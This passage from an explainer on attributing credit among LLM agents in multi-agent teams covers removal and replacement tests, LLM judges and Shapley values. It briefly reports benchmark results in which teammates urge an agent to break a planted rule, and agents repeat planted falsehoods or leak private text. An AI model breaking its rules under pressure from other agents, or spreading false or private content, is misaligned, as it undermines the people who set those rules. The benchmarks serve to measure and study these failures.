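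Because rerunning teams is expensive, some researchers use a language model to predict how a team would have done without a given member. Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of actually removing members, for every combination of members. On the crafting tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, and most of the errors were predictions of success for reduced teams that failed.

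Using a stronger judge didn't consistently help. GPT-5.4 overestimated the reduced teams' success rates more than GPT-5-mini did. More elaborate prompts didn't solve the problem either. Reduced versions of teams with an orchestrator succeeded only 11% to 15% of the time on average, and judges with these prompts overestimated their success rates by 43 to 47 percentage points.

The judges were sometimes better at ranking the reduced teams. When workers communicated only through the orchestrator, the judges' ranking correlated with the real one at 0.67 to 0.80. When workers could also message each other, the ranking was close to useless, with a correlation between −0.08 and 0.14. Imagined removals are cheap enough to help choose which real ones to run first. Judging every combination on the crafting tasks cost about $7 per team design, compared with $264 for running them.

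*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) also has a judge divide the credit directly from the team's conversation, which shows who changed their answer after reading a teammate's. It uses Shapley values only when the agents don't communicate, because a team that communicates would have to be run again for each subset of its members.

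Judges that divide credit this way aren't very accurate. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Pengyi Jiang, Xiaoguang Zhu and Quanyan Zhu, tested one on 50 medical questions. The judge's ranking of three agents correlated at 0.48 with the ranking by exact Shapley values. Removing one agent at a time did somewhat better, at 0.58.

Jiang and colleagues' own method scored 0.81. It also uses a language model, but only to trace each scored part of the answer back through the messages it came from. In one example, agent B supplies a key fact, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer from B's original version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none because E didn't use its version. The method needs only one run of the team, about 14 model calls per question compared with 96 for exact Shapley values. The three agents in this test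 worked on separate parts of each question without interacting, which probably made the tracing easier.

### Teammates who cover the gap

Removal can also underrate useful members. The office team in *Agents that Matter* included two agents with identical roles and tools for customer records and email. Adding the second brought no further gain, so removing either one made almost no difference. On these tasks, rankings from single removals correlated at only 0.10 to 0.50 with rankings from Shapley values.

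In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported tests on four five-agent workflows, with 50 cases each: summarising meetings, answering numerical questions about tables, applying legal rules, and giving safe medical advice. They first traced each agent's credit in an undisturbed run. Then they removed an agent or made it produce errors, and measured how much the score fell. The table shows each agent's share of the total in the numerical workflow.

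| Agent's job | Traced credit (%) | Loss from strong errors (%) | Loss from removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the values | 54 | 53 | 89 |
| B finds the calculation rule | 34 | 14 | 8 |
| C does the calculation | 12 | 31 | 1 |
| D explains and gives the answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E passes the answer on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C accounted for 1% of the losses, but C's errors accounted for 31%. The most likely explanation is that D can do the arithmetic when C is missing, but accepts C's result even when it is wrong. A removal test alone would make C look unimportant, although the team relies on C whenever it is present.

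Across the four workflows, the traced credit predicted fairly well which agents' errors would do the most damage. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong errors, 0.81 for removing an agent, and 0.61 for weak errors, which often didn't affect the score.

Each workflow's correlation compares only five agents, and one of them is always E, which passes the answer on and ranks last or joint last in every list. Recalculating from the published averages without E lowers the correlation for medium errors from 0.87 to 0.75. That is still a reasonable match, but it is based on only four agents in each of four workflows.

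Agents at the end of a team can still do harm, despite E's zeros. Jiang and colleagues built another workflow whose last agent merged and formatted the others' work. That agent got little credit for content, but disturbing it could make the whole system's score collapse.

### A solver, a copier, a second solver and a dispatcher

Suppose a team of four has 100 tasks:

- A, the solver, gets 80 right alone.
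- B, the copier, can't solve the tasks and repeats A's answer. If A is missing, B leaves its answer blank.
- C, the second solver, works without reading anyone else's answers and solves the same 80 tasks as A.
- D, the dispatcher, passes the tasks to the others, A's answers to B, and everyone's answers to an automatic majority vote.

The team scores 80, so A would match it in a solo baseline. Suppose we remove each member in turn, then replace each in turn with a weaker model that solves only 50 of the 80 tasks but can copy and forward messages correctly. We also record the first three members' answers before they see anyone else's.

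| Member | Team score if removed | Team score if replaced | Own right answers before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, solver | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| B, copier | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| C, second solver | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| D, dispatcher | 0 | 80 | none expected |

Removal alone makes the dispatcher look like the only valuable member, because the other agents receive no tasks without it. A, B and C all look worthless, so the test can't distinguish the copier from the redundant solver, or even from the solver it copies.

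Replacing an agent with a weaker model corrects the dispatcher's score, since the weaker model forwards messages just as well. It also distinguishes A from C. When the weaker model replaces A, B copies its mistakes, and their two votes beat C's correct one on 30 tasks. Replacing C makes no difference because A and B outvote it. B and C still look the same under this test, and only the recorded answers distinguish them.

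Each member has a different combination of results across the three tests. Removal identifies the role the team can't run without, replacement tests whether that role needs a capable model, and the early answers show which members can solve the tasks.

B might also be able to solve the tasks but copy A anyway, as many conforming agents do. It would then have 80 correct answers on record, like C. The run with a weaker A still reveals the copying, because B's correct final answers drop to 50, as A's do, while C's stay at 80. Saving every member's answers during these runs, as well as the team score, is therefore useful. Final answers also distinguish B from an idle agent, which would leave them blank even when A is present.

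#### What the tests cost

For a four-member team, these tests need nine versions: the original, four with one member removed, and four with one member replaced. On 100 tasks, that makes 900 team runs. Recording the early answers adds at most three calls per task. In general, a team of *n* members needs 2*n* + 1 versions.

Shapley values require scores for all 2ⁿ combinations of agents, or 16 for this team. Each agent's value is the average amount it adds to the score when the agents join in a random order. The team scores 80 once it has D and at least one of A and C. D adds those 80 points unless it joins before both A and C, so it gets two thirds of 80, or 53.3. A adds them only if it joins after D and before C, which happens in one of the six possible orders of A, C and D, so A gets 13.3, and so does C. B gets 0. The values separate the copier, B, from the second solver, C, but they give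 the dispatcher, D, the most credit and don't show that B follows A rather than C.

The difference in cost grows quickly with team size. For a team of ten, the three tests require running 21 versions of the team, while Shapley values require 1,024. In *Agents that Matter*, running the full team and each single removal cost $11 to $513 per team design, depending on the tasks, while running all combinations cost $41 to $1,417.

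Real scores are also noisier than those in the table. If a team succeeds on 80% of tasks, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of nearly 6. That is too much noise to reliably detect a member that rescues the team on 2% of tasks. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 3,200 tasks for each version of the team. Using the same tasks for both versions helps, because some tasks are hard for any team.

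### Following a planted marker

Another approach is to measure what agents do with information, regardless of the team's score. The attention-masking scores for the planner and solver and the counts of exchanges in the cooking game did this for particular teams. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general set of 900 tasks in software engineering, software operations and data engineering. In each task, the researchers plant something and track it through the team. The table shows the best and worst results among four fairly small models.

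| What the researchers plant | What they measure | Best (%) | Worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that teammates then urge an agent to break | Share of the agent's messages that break it | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| An exact marker, such as the name of a data source | How far through the team it travels | 94.0 | 62.6 |
| A false statement given to one agent | Share of later messages that rely on it | 17.7 | 40.3 |
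| Private text from an earlier task | Share that turns up in the next task | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Mazumder and colleagues give an example of why removing or replacing one agent at a time is useful. One agent tells its team to use a verified version of some software, a second names a different version, and a third writes the final deployment file. The file is complete and passes every check, but it omits the verified version.

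Losses like this were most common where several agents' messages came together. In teams running on GPT-4.1 mini, markers travelled half the distance on average when separate branches merged, but nearly the full distance when every agent could message every other. Across the four models, a handover in a merging team was 1.6 to 5 times as likely to lose the marker as one in a simple chain.

Two tests could be run on the team of four without removing an agent. A planted marker would show whether D forwards messages in full, including details that don't affect the score. A false statement given only to A would turn up in B's answers but not in C's.

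However, these measures don't show how much a member contributes. An agent that only copies messages would pass the marker on perfectly. An agent that sends only blank messages breaks no rules, repeats no falsehoods and leaks nothing, so it would score well on three of the four measures. The marker would reveal it only if the marker couldn't get past it by another route. Mazumder and colleagues also didn't test whether their measures predict success on the task, so a team in which one member does all the useful work could still score well on all four.
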